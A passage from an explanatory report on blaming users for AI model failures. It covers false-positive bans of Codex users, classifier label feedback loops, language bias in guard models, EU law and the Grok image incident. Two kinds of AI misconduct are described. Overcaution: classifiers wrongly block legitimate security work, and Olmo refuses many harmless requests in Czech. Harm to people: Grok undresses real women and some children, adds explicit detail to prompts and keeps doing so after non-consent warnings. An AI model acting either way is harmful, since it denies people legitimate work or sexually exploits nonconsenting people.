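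In reply to a complaint, the engineer, Tarun Gogineni, wrote on X that the blocks resulted from "difficult decision boundaries", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that a fix was coming. Cornelißen (2026), in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*, found no accompanying official statement or policy change. OpenAI has not said how many accounts it restricted, but its Codex documentation acknowledges that legitimate or unrelated activity can trigger a safeguard.

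Koebler interprets the restrictions as big AI companies protecting other big companies from customers who want control of their own devices. Matt Brown, a security researcher quoted by VPNLab.io, instead thinks AI companies are under pressure not to help criminal hackers and so set their filters too strictly. Every block Brown had seen on reverse engineering matched the "cyber" category. The restored account and Gogineni's statement fit Brown's explanation better, but neither rules out Koebler's.

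If the users are right, these were false positives and there was no unsafe output to attribute. Such false positives are hard to prevent because an owner and an attacker may give an agent the same commands. An owner who wants to remove adverts from a television and an attacker looking for a way to break into other people's televisions both have to extract and read the television's software. Proof that the user owns the device, or a check on what they did after reading the software, would help distinguish owners from attackers.

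Claude Code users also complained, but about refusals and interruptions; all the reports of bans were about Codex. According to Cornelißen, when a classifier flags a request to Anthropic's Fable models or Opus 5.5 as cyber-related, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8. The session stays on that model until the user switches back. Anthropic's documentation describes this as "expected routing for these domains, not an account flag". Users have reported false alarms in Claude Code too, including one user who was analysing a network driver for their own 3D printer.

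A user mistakenly switched to an older model might get an hour of worse work. The mistaken ban left log4j without access for 11 days. Under the threshold rule, an operator needs much weaker evidence to switch a user's model than to ban the user, and a classifier that can't determine who owns a television may be accurate enough only for switching models.

OpenAI had been receiving similar complaints since at least June. In *Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive*, a developer described losing a ChatGPT Pro account on 21 June after testing the security of their team's own app, and then losing the appeal. In *Security researcher warned for cyber abuse*, a penetration tester, someone companies pay to attack their systems, described receiving two warnings. OpenAI lifted the first after the tester explained their work, but upheld the second. The tester didn't know what triggered the second, so outsiders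 can't tell whether OpenAI treated the same conduct inconsistently or had found something worse.

Some users doubted that a person had read their appeal. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, the recruiter who had pasted in CVs from people who simulate attacks for a living received a rejection with the same wording that other users had quoted in unrelated cases. A user in *Pro 20x Account Deactivated Due to Potential Guardrail False Positives* was rejected within ten minutes, though others in that discussion seem to have got their accounts back. Staff often use templates even for careful decisions, so the shared wording is weak evidence that nobody read the appeal. The ten-minute rejection is more suspicious, but a person could read a short case in that time.

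Forum posts can't show how often OpenAI gets these decisions wrong. People whose appeals succeed have less reason to post, and a malicious user could tell the same story as an innocent one. The posts do show that users often have to guess what triggered the decision. The recruiter thought it was the CVs and the developer thought it was the app testing, but either could have been wrong and so appealed on the wrong grounds.

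A separate wave of ChatGPT deactivations in early November is even harder to interpret. *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, reported complaints from many users, including some who paid $200 a month. OpenAI's support account directed them to the appeal process without giving a cause or saying how many accounts were affected. OpenAI's help page lists possible reasons including unsafe content, account sharing, a suspected break-in and failure to verify one's identity. Nothing reported so far connects this wave to the reverse engineering bans.

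Google also reversed a much-discussed ban in November, but the case provides no evidence about how well Google identifies misuse of its models, because the ban had nothing to do with AI use. A developer lost a Google account while trying to complete an identity check for Antigravity, Google's coding agent, and many people blamed Antigravity. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google called the ban "a mistake on our part" and traced it to its systems for detecting hijacked accounts.

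Google said its standard approach to misuse of Gemini or Antigravity is to warn the user and then disable only that service. A wrongful ban from the whole account could also take away someone's email, photos and password resets, so C1 would be far higher for the same evidence. Google restored the developer's account within a day, after the developer's post had reached millions of people and a Google DeepMind employee had promised a fix, but most people have only the appeal form.

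### Blocking the output without penalising the player

AI Dungeon avoids wrongful bans over private play by not banning players for it. Its developer, Latitude, stopped having staff read players' stories in August 2021 and later adopted what it calls the Walls Approach. According to AI Dungeon, the game generates several continuations for each turn and runs them through a filter for content that sexually exploits children. The player gets a continuation that passes or, if none does, a message that explains this and suggests ways to go on. No person reviews the case, and the account isn't flagged.

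This suits model failures well. Suppose the model writes something prohibited in 1% of continuations of an innocent story, and the game generates four each turn. If the four were independent, all of them would be prohibited about once in 100 million turns. It will happen more often than that because they continue the same story, but the player will still usually get a harmless one and never learn that anything went wrong.

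The main objection is that the design also spares persistent abusers, such as the players who AI Dungeon acknowledges had been publishing stories of child sexual exploitation. Without penalties, they can try as often as they like and learn a little from each block about what the filter detects.

Generating several continuations can help an abusive player. Suppose the filter misses 2% of prohibited passages, and the player has pushed the story so far that all four continuations are prohibited. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8% a turn, compared with 2% if the game generated only one. After 25 such turns, the chance that the player has received at least one prohibited passage is 87%. If the game suspended players after five such turns, the chance would be 33%. These figures assume that the filter's mistakes are independent, which overstates the player's chances,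 because a filter that catches one version of a scene will probably catch the next.

Whether a service can reasonably choose never to act against an account depends on what an abuser can do with the output. AI Dungeon still moderates anything players publish, so the service mainly tolerates private attempts to get prohibited fiction. A ban would prevent little further harm if the same person could write the story by hand. A service that offers coding agents would take a much larger risk with the same policy, because one working piece of malware in 25 attempts may be enough to attack a hospital.

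An operator could combine the two approaches by always blocking the output and considering a penalty only for what the user types after a block. Someone whose story went wrong by accident will usually accept a different continuation or steer the story elsewhere, whereas someone who rewords the same request after each of ten blocks has provided evidence of intent in their own words. However, the operator would have to keep some record of private stories, which would reduce players' privacy.

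### Notice, reasons and appeal under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates how online services moderate what their users post. Several of its rules would help a user wrongly blamed for a model's output, if they applied. They don't all cover the same services.

In the text adopted by the Council of the European Union, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information at a user's request, to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when they suspend or close an account over what the user provided. The statement must include the facts the service relied on, the rule it thinks the user broke, any use of automation, and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms, which also spread users' content to the public, to offer a free internal complaint system. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated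 means alone. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent certified body, though its decisions don't bind either side. *All DSA Articles*, an unofficial guide, notes that micro and small platforms are exempt from most of the platform rules.

Article 23 deals with users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content". As reproduced in Prighter's *Measures and protection against misuse* (2025), it requires platforms to suspend such users for a reasonable period after a warning. The platform must assess each case individually and consider at least the following:

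- the number of illegal items in a given period
- their share of everything the user provided
- the gravity of the misuse and its consequences
- the user's intention, "where it is possible to identify it"

The second item would correct some of the unfairness of counting flags, because 40 illegal items among 50 suggest something different from 40 among 100,000. Under the last item, a platform may still suspend a user whose intention it can't determine, but it may not ignore good evidence of innocence. Article 23 covers only illegal content, while many AI services ban people for legal content that breaks their own rules.

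Articles 17 and 23 concern information that the user provides, so applying them to a chatbot again raises the question of what to attribute to the user. A prompt clearly counts. If a user asks for help with an essay and the model adds something illegal, it is hard to argue that the user provided it. A service could reply that the output exists only because of the user's request, which is a much stronger argument when the user asked for the illegal part.

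It is also uncertain how much of a chatbot the DSA covers. On 31 August 2026 ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*), and OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. But the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* classes ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms. Article 23 is addressed to "providers of online platforms", so the designation doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user the protection of Article 23 or the right to complain under Article 20.

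Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function must now meet duties such as risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reporting. They expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the wider questions over the coming months. One open question is whether features that let users publish chats or custom chatbots make part of the service a platform. A ban over a private Codex session would be harder to bring under the platform rules, because nothing in the session reaches the public.

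Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) states that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall within the Act, and its data excludes the rest. The report also says that the official reporting templates don't always suit a service like Claude.ai. European users therefore can't rely on these reports to learn how often Anthropic bans people over ordinary chats.

Operators could follow the main ideas of the DSA even where it doesn't bind them. The most useful fact to include in a notice would be whether the flag came from the user's own words, a file they uploaded or the model's reply. With the date and product as well, the recruiter could have found the right conversation instead of guessing. Companies have good reason to withhold the classifier's score or the phrase that triggered it, because those details could teach abusers how to avoid detection. But an abuser learns very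 little from being told that the problem was in a reply on 14 June.

### Reports to child-protection bodies

Operators must also report some material to the authorities. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it, so an operator can't set its own reporting threshold by weighing the harm of wrong reports against the harm of missed ones. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services to tell the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety.

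Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a code calculated from an uploaded image with the codes of known abuse images. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for abuse images not yet in any database, and 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. For earlier periods it counted pieces of content (421, 613 and then 5,005) instead of reports, so the increase in 2026 may be larger or smaller than it looks.

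Attribution is unusually clear in the largest group, uploads of known images, because the model didn't create the image and a false match is very unlikely. An investigator still has to find out who used the account, since a thief might have taken it over or an operator's customer might have sent the file through the operator's product. The classifier for new images is more prone to error because it has to judge what a picture shows, and it might flag a parent's photo of a child in the bath.

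Anthropic's categories don't show how many reports, if any, concerned material that a model generated. Those reports need the most care in explaining how the material came to be made. If an image generator produces an illegal picture from an innocent request and the operator reports only that the account "generated" it, the police may reasonably suspect that the user asked for it. An operator can apologize for a mistaken ban and restore the account, but it can't undo a police search of someone's home. The report should include the user's exact request, any preset or hidden instruction, and whether the user uploaded the material, asked for it or received it without asking.

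## Labelling flagged conversations for training data and misuse statistics

Developers use flagged conversations to train the next classifier, to test it and to count how much misuse they have stopped. If a reviewer records a model failure as abuse and the user is banned, an operator can restore the account in a minute. But the wrong label may already be in the training data, the test set and the misuse statistics, and someone has to find and correct it in each.

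According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, if automated systems flag a consumer chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. It may therefore hold a score for five years after deleting the conversation that could show whether the score was right. Anthropic's notice on model training lists flagged inputs and outputs as a source of training data, and building tools that detect harmful content as one use of that data. The company may also reuse the material for newer models.

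### How a model failure trains the next classifier

Suppose locksmiths have 2,000 conversations a month with a chatbot about opening locks for customers who have lost their keys. The model has a flaw, and in 5% of these conversations it adds advice on entering an occupied house unnoticed. The output check catches all 100 cases, and reviewers label them "abuse" because the text is plainly unsafe. Ten burglars also ask about locks that month, and their conversations get the same label.

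The next classifier trains on 110 conversations about locks labelled "abuse" and hardly any labelled "harmless", because nobody reviewed the other 1,900. It learns that talk of pins and cylinders predicts abuse. The following month it flags 600 of the locksmiths' prompts, most of which get good replies. If the service treats a flag as a label, all 600 go into the next training set as abuse, and the classifier trained on that set will associate lock terms with abuse even more strongly.

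After engineers fix the flaw in the model, it stops giving burglary advice, but the classifier still associates locks with abuse. Its flags may even look more convincing, because a reviewer who tries an old request on the repaired model will get a harmless answer.

Fresh human labels can limit this kind of drift. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) proves a bound for models that train partly on data labelled by earlier models. If each round of training adds at most δ of bias, and each new batch has m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total bias added is at most δ(m + k)/m. The limit is 10δ with 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels, and 2δ with equal numbers. But the human labels have to be better than the model's, and a reviewer who sees only the burglary advice will make the same mistake as the model and blame the locksmith.

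### A perfect score on the wrong labels

Ordinary testing won't reveal the problem, because the test set contains the same labelling errors. In another invented example, a service labels 10,000 flagged conversations as abuse, but 2,000 were really model failures. A classifier that reproduces the labels flags all 10,000. Its precision measured against those labels is 100%, but its true precision is 80%, because the users in 2,000 of the conversations did nothing wrong.

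A better classifier would get a worse score. The table compares the first classifier with one that correctly leaves out the 2,000 model failures.

| Classifier | Precision on the test labels | Recall on the test labels | True precision | True recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduces the labels | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Recognises model failures | 100% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

On the test labels, the second classifier appears to miss 2,000 abusers. A developer choosing between the two would probably release the first.

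More data of the same kind makes the developer more confident but doesn't make the classifier more accurate. If the classifier matches the labels on all 1,000 test conversations, the developer can be 95% confident that it disagrees with the labels less than 0.3% of the time. With 100,000 conversations, the limit falls to 0.003%, but in both cases 20% of the accusations are wrong.

Random labelling mistakes are less dangerous than misattributed model failures. If reviewers mislabel one conversation in five at random, the classifier can't predict which ones, so its answers will often differ from the labels and somebody may investigate. Misattributed model failures have a pattern, such as a shared topic, model version or language, that a classifier can learn.

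*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of errors in image test sets, describes common methods for finding bad labels, which look for examples where a trained model's prediction differs from the label. Those methods would find a locksmith whom a reviewer had mislabelled by accident, but probably not the 100 whom reviewers had all mislabelled for the same reason, because the model's predictions would match those labels.

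### Errors in existing safety data

Wrong labels are common even in data that researchers prepared with some care. In *Protect* (2025), which describes safety classifiers for businesses, a second model relabelled the training data and changed about 21% of the labels. The changes mainly cleared items wrongly marked as violations. The second model could also be mistaken, so 21% is a rate of disagreement, not a measured error rate.

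*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on an open prompt classifier, examines the classifier's remaining errors on public benchmarks and concludes that most of the harmful prompts it seemed to have missed were mislabelled. The developers have an interest in reaching that conclusion about their own product. They also reviewed only cases where the classifier disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong labels it agreed with.

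Some labels become wrong when they are reused to answer a new question. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) examined two widely used collections of paired replies in which annotators had chosen one reply over the other. Researchers often treat the chosen reply as safe and the rejected one as unsafe. In PKU-SafeRLHF, however, annotators had marked the *safer* of two replies, and both could be harmful. GPT-4o-mini judged the chosen reply unsafe in 82% of 43,452 pairs. In the other collection, HH-RLHF, it judged the rejected reply safe in 87% of 49,388 pairs. Across both collections, only 12% of pairs had a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one.

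When an abuse team trains an intent classifier on the label "unsafe output", it treats a judgement about the text as a judgement about the person. This is a mistake even if the reviewer applied the label correctly.

### Outcomes nobody sees

Selective labels are labels that exist for only some cases because of an earlier decision. The standard example, from Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, is bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a court can learn whether a released defendant commits another crime, but not whether a detained defendant would have. Any tool that predicts reoffending therefore has to learn from the people judges released. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the other fields where researchers have encountered the problem.

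Abuse detection data has two gaps. Reviewers label only the conversations that a classifier flagged, so the team learns little about the rest, including the abuse the classifier missed and innocent conversations on the same topics. And once the operator bans someone, nobody can see what that person would have done next. If the operator bans a locksmith over a conversation that looks like burglary advice, the record ends there, without the years of routine questions about lock cylinders that would have followed.

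Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that retraining only on cases with observed outcomes can take a model as far from the right answer as its parameters allow. Their example can be pictured as a lender whose applicants would all repay. The lender accepts one kind of applicant, 10% of the total, and rejects the rest. Everyone it accepts repays, so each retraining strengthens the model's preference for that kind. If the model had been trained on everyone's outcomes, it would have scored both kinds equally. The example is extreme because the model has a single parameter, so raising one group's score must lower the other's. But it doesn't require anyone to change their behaviour in response to the model.

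Valdrighi and colleagues handle the unknown outcomes of rejected applicants by giving each one a lowest and a highest plausible chance of repayment and training against the worse case. For one round of retraining, the distance from the correct model is at most a constant times the average width of these ranges, with the width set to zero for accepted applicants. In a lending simulation, their results were close to those of a lender who knew every outcome. An abuse team could narrow its own ranges by labelling a sample of the conversations its classifier did not flag.

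### Who bears the errors

The label "abuse" can be accurate on average but much less accurate for some groups than for others. In the example with 10,000 flagged conversations, suppose that 9,000 are in English and 1,000 are in a language the model handles badly. If 1,200 of the 2,000 model failures are in English and 800 are in the other language, the label is right for 80% of all the conversations, but for 87% of those in English and only 20% of the rest. The same could happen to people in a profession, such as locksmiths or penetration testers, whose ordinary questions trigger a flaw in the model.

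In *Like trainer, like bot?* (2017), Binns, Veale and colleagues warned that moderation classifiers pick up the norms of the people who label their data. In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Annotators were less likely to label these tweets offensive when the researchers told them the probable dialect, so some of the bias came from how people had labelled the data. The same year, Davidson and colleagues found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

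The problem also appears later in training, in the reward models that score a language model's replies. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, found that reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often on African American Language than on what they call White Mainstream English, and often gave African American Language lower scores.

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages, using harmless sentences that resemble hate speech, such as a reply that quotes an insult to object to it, and hateful sentences that contain no slurs or swear words. The errors varied, as the results for two of the systems show.

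| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both systems had their lowest false positive rates in Hindi, but only because they understand less Hindi and so flag less of it, which leaves its speakers exposed to abuse. The rates should be lower in everyday use, because Sabadin and colleagues chose deliberately confusing sentences and tested the systems on hate speech, whereas they normally judge requests to chatbots. The differences between languages are harder to dismiss. The larger models were much better than a small one at telling the two kinds of sentence apart in nine languages, but barely better in Arabic and Hindi.

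Chatbots' refusal rates vary by language, and refused users often reword their requests, which makes them look persistent. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), one version of the open model Olmo refused 48% of a set of harmless requests in Czech and 10% in Chinese. A team that treated rewording as a sign of abuse would mislabel harmless conversations in Czech far more often than in Chinese, and would then train on those labels.

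### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (June 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It reports that 560 of them (67%) had used AI to prepare for attacks by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one computer to others inside a network.

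The full report, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), explains how the accounts were selected. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators identified them, and Anthropic banned them. The team then selected those with enough detail to classify, summarized each account's activity, and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

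The 67% is therefore a share of well-documented accounts that Anthropic had already judged malicious. It is not a share of Claude's users, or even of all banned accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025 alone. The figure also doesn't show what most attackers do with AI, because some kinds of attack are easier to detect. For example, if 1,000 attackers use a chatbot to write malware and another 1,000 use it to write deceptive emails, a service that catches 60% of the first group and 15% of the second will ban 600 malware writers and 150 email writers. Malware writers would then make up 80% of the banned accounts, though they are only half of the attackers.

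The sample can't show how often Anthropic bans the wrong people either. Every account in it counts as malicious because Anthropic banned it, so a mistaken ban would add an attacker to the total. Mistakes are probably rarer here than among bans in general, since investigators had a lot of material on each account. The median account used 16 different techniques. A single bad reply to an innocent question is unlikely to produce that many, but a long agent session or a week of legitimate penetration testing might. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, and if the agent chose a technique without being asked, the count would still attribute it to the user.

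Anthropic also reported that the share of accounts with a risk score of medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise. For it to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to catch the riskier accounts at about 2.6 times the earlier rate while catching the others at the same rate. That is a large improvement, so a real change in behaviour seems likely. But the risk score draws on the output of Anthropic's safety classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could also move accounts between risk levels.

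The data is good evidence that people used Claude for these purposes, and it helps investigators compare the accounts they have caught. For instance, lateral movement was the technique that best distinguished high-risk accounts. Anthropic has used the findings to extend its classifiers, which is sensible, but it means the next sample will contain more of the kinds of misuse that the classifiers learned to detect from this one.

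Such limits tend to be left out when other people repeat the figures. Verizon used some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, and TechTarget then described them as findings about how "attackers" use AI. A careful reader could still find out that Anthropic had supplied the data, but the word "attackers" doesn't indicate that these were people one company had caught.

Misattribution can also distort a trend. In the example with 10,000 flagged conversations, 8,000 were abuse and 2,000 were model failures, but a service that counts them all as abuse will report 10,000 cases. If a new model fails twice as often, model failures will rise to 4,000 and the service will report 20% more abuse, even though users' behavior hasn't changed.

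### Better labels and what they cost

The most useful change is to record whether a malicious user or a model failure caused the unsafe text, in addition to the separate labels for prompts and replies that Llama Guard introduced. The cause matters because the same conversation can be suitable for one purpose and not another. The locksmith's transcript is a good example of unsafe text, and does harm only when it is also used as an example of a malicious user.

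| Recorded cause | Label for training the output classifier | Label for training the intent classifier | Counts as misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Unsafe | Malicious | Yes |
| Model failure | Unsafe | Innocent | No |
| Injected instruction | Unsafe | Innocent user | Separately, as a third party's attack |
| Classifier error | Safe | Innocent, if the request was | No |
| Unclear | Unsafe, if the text plainly is | Leave out | Separately, as unclear |

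Finding the cause takes much longer than judging the text, because the reviewer has to read the whole conversation and perhaps re-run the request. At six minutes each, 10,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. Software can do some of the work. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to relabel 32,460 safety examples and accepted a label when all three agreed. People had to decide the remaining 12,327 (38%). Labellers would probably agree less often about cause than about content.

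The random sample of 400 flags suggested earlier for estimating base rates is enough for the misuse statistics. If 320 of them turn out to be misuse, the service can report about 8,000 cases, give or take 400, instead of 10,000. Reviewing the sample takes 40 hours. It doesn't correct the training data, because the team still won't know which of the 9,600 unread conversations are mislabelled.

Reviewers also need a way to say that they can't tell. *DT-Guard* (2026), a classifier, learns from data with separate labels for intent, type of risk and safety, and the safety label can be "borderline". But an uncertain label helps only if researchers keep it. Ferrao and colleagues let annotators choose "uncertain safe" or "uncertain harmful", then merged these into safe and harmful for training. Merging uncertain cases into the wrong category can add many errors. Sabadin and colleagues tested a small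 version of Qwen3Guard, which has a "controversial" category. In ten of the languages they tested, it flagged 40% to 50% of the harmless sentences, and 78% to 85% when they counted "controversial" as a flag too.

Using an "unclear" label gives the classifier fewer difficult examples, which are the ones it most needs. Reviewers with a daily quota may also choose the label to save time. A second reviewer could check a sample of the unclear cases, and the service could publish how many there are so that people notice a sudden rise.

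Random audits of unflagged traffic address the selective labels directly, but they are inefficient when abuse is rare. In the invented day of traffic from the earlier base-rate calculation, the classifier misses 30 unsafe outputs among nearly 100 million conversations. A random sample of 10,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Reviewers can find more by sampling more heavily where they expect problems, then weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. If 20 of the 30 are among the 10,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores, reading a random 1,000 of those would find about two. Each would count as ten in the estimate, because reviewers read one in ten of that group.

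Audits can also supply the ordinary conversations about locks, labelled "harmless", that the locksmith classifier lacked. Some developers write such examples instead. *HaloGuard 1.0* pairs each kind of harmful request in its training data with a harmless one on the same topic and with similar vocabulary. It includes both kinds in 46 languages so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat a foreign script as a sign of harm. Invented examples avoid the main objection to audits, that staff read the private conversations of people nobody suspects, but they cover only the confusions the developer thought of.

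Checking whether a classifier treats languages equally requires reading even more conversations. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if the true error rate were 10% in all of ten languages, a test with 100 cases in each would show a gap of about nine percentage points between the best and the worst by chance. To detect a language with an error rate five points higher than the rest, a tester needs about 800 cases per language. For 20 languages, that is 16,000 conversations, which would take 1,600 hours to read at six minutes each.

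Successful appeals provide corrected labels with little extra work, since somebody has already investigated. The operator needs a case number that leads to every copy of the label, so that restoring the account also corrects the training set, the test set and the published count. A classifier trained on the wrong label will keep its effect until the developer retrains it. Appeals alone correct few labels, because few banned users appeal. If 10% of the 2,000 wrongly labelled users appealed and half of them won, 100 labels would change, and the share of correct "abuse" labels would rise from 80% to 80.8%. The successful appeals would mostly come from people with the time and language skills to argue, so the group with the worst labels might get the fewest corrections. When an appeal shows that the model was at fault, the team should therefore search for similar cases and review them too.

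Finally, the abuse team should send confirmed model failures to the people who train the model, or to the developer if the operator only rents it. Of the remedies, only this one reduces the number of future victims as well as the number of wrong labels. Because it shares private conversations with another team, someone has to remove names and other identifying details first. It can also backfire if engineers respond by teaching the model to refuse anything about locks, because locksmiths will then reword their questions and be flagged for doing so. The training example should pair the locksmith's question with an answer that explains how to open the customer's door and doesn't include advice on burglary.

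## Deciding who is accountable: user, operator or developer

When an unsafe output hurts somebody, a court or regulator may have to decide who is responsible. The company's label for the conversation is then one side's evidence. The decision also differs from an abuse team's because several parties can share the blame. Proof that a user asked for an illegal image is a good reason to ban the user, but it doesn't clear the company whose model generated it.

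### The arguments for each side

The argument for holding users responsible is that they choose what to do with the tool. Someone who uploads a classmate's photo and asks an image generator to remove her clothes picks the victim and the act, and the developer knows neither in advance. Some users also work hard to get past safeguards, and a law that let them blame the tool would remove much of their reason to stop. Making developers liable for everything users do would also hurt innocent users, because the cheapest way to avoid lawsuits is to refuse anything that resembles a prohibited request.

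Developers choose the training data, the safeguards and the release date. They can usually foresee what some users will ask for, though not which users will ask. A change to a model affects every user at once, whereas the police have to find offenders individually. Developers also earn money from the product and hold most of the evidence about what went wrong.

An operator has some of each kind of control. Latitude chose the unscreened text on which it fine-tuned AI Dungeon's model, so it is fair to hold it accountable for that choice, but it couldn't have removed the unsafe text from OpenAI's base model.

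### Grok in January 2026

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People on the social network X can use it by mentioning its account in a reply. According to Deepfake Watch's *Blame the User, Not the Bot*, xAI switched on a one-click image-editing feature on 29 December 2025. Users soon replied to women's photos asking Grok to undress the women or put them in bikinis, and Grok's account posted the results publicly.

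KEYT reports that researchers at the AI detection company Copyleaks thought the trend might have begun with adult-content creators who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as marketing. Other users almost immediately made similar requests about women who did not appear to have consented. Musk reposted bikini pictures of himself and of Bill Gates.

Deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed the images Grok's account posted over 24 hours and found that about 6,700 an hour, or 85% of its output, were sexually suggestive or nudifying (Fortune, 2026). The five other leading sites for such images averaged 79 an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok generated in 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised, including about 23,000 that depicted children.

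The figure for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so its margin of error from chance alone is roughly 20%. The group counted sexualised images, which may not all be illegal, but Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls all 23,000 child sexual abuse material.

### Requested and unrequested images

Users asked for most of the output that made Grok notorious. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 50,000 requests and more than 20,000 images from the week to 1 January, and found that words such as "her", "remove", "bikini" and "clothing" were very common. People made these requests in public replies, so anyone could see who had asked for what, which is rare in an abuse case.

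Whether each request was misuse depends on xAI's rules. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) notes that the policy prohibited sexualising children, so anyone who asked for that was plainly seeking an unsafe output. A request for a bikini picture of an adult is less clear, since xAI's ban on pornographic depictions of real people might not cover it, but the woman in the picture is a victim either way.

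There is much less evidence of unrequested images in January. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* mentions users who received pictures of minors in minimal clothing without a clearly sexual prompt. This claim seems to come from a post by Grok itself, so it is weak evidence. The Verge's test in August 2025 is better evidence that Grok's image tools could add nudity without a typed request for it.

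Both the user and the company may have contributed to some images. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament who is suing over sexualised images of her, says Grok's maker admits that it "rewrote user requests to add its own graphic details", according to Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), a Reuters report. Suppose a user types "put her in a bikini" and the software expands this into a more explicit instruction before the image model receives it. The user is responsible for seeking a sexualised picture of a stranger, but the company added the more explicit details. An investigator can tell who contributed what only with a log that contains both versions of the prompt.

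### X's response

On 3 January X announced that anyone prompting Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". A legal scholar writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2026) described this as blaming the users, and said it was unclear whether X had acted against any of them. Musk appeared to endorse an X user's remark that blaming Grok was like blaming a pen for what someone writes, though OutFront Magazine based this only on other outlets' reports.

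Grok is like a pen in that the user chooses the victim. But someone using a pen has to draw the picture, while Grok made realistic pictures for people who couldn't have made them, and its own account published them. Grok could also have refused. A closer comparison is a print shop that produces whatever customers order and hangs it in the window. A customer who orders an illegal picture is guilty, and the shop may well be too.

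On 14 January Musk wrote that he knew of no naked underage images generated by Grok, and that Grok refused illegal requests. He said that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected, which the company would fix as a bug. His account leaves out the most common case in the evidence, in which a user made a plain request and Grok complied.

By then xAI had limited the feature to paying users, on 9 January, and it added technical restrictions on 14 January. It said it had blocked images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". In early February Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people after users warned that the subjects did not consent. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that in June Wired found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes still on Grok's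 website.

The restrictions are relevant to xAI's responsibility because it could have imposed them in December. They weren't fully effective, so they don't show that xAI could have prevented all the abuse. But a company that can restrict a feature within two weeks has more control over how it is used than a pen manufacturer has over what people write.

### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

As of early December 2026, SpaceX owns both xAI and X, so the developer and the operator can't easily blame each other.

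| Case | What it is about | Current state |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Whether X protected people from illegal content | Open since 12 January |
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok | Open since 26 January |
| Asato, London High Court | Misuse of private information and data protection | The company filed its defence, dated 29 October |
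| Women's proposed class action, California | Sexual deepfakes of the plaintiffs | A judge refused in September to pause it or move it to Texas |
| Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, California | Images that users requested beneath the plaintiff's own photo | Al-Khatahtbeh sued on 18 November |
| Virginia and Oregon | Misleading safety claims and missing safeguards | The states sued on 23 November |

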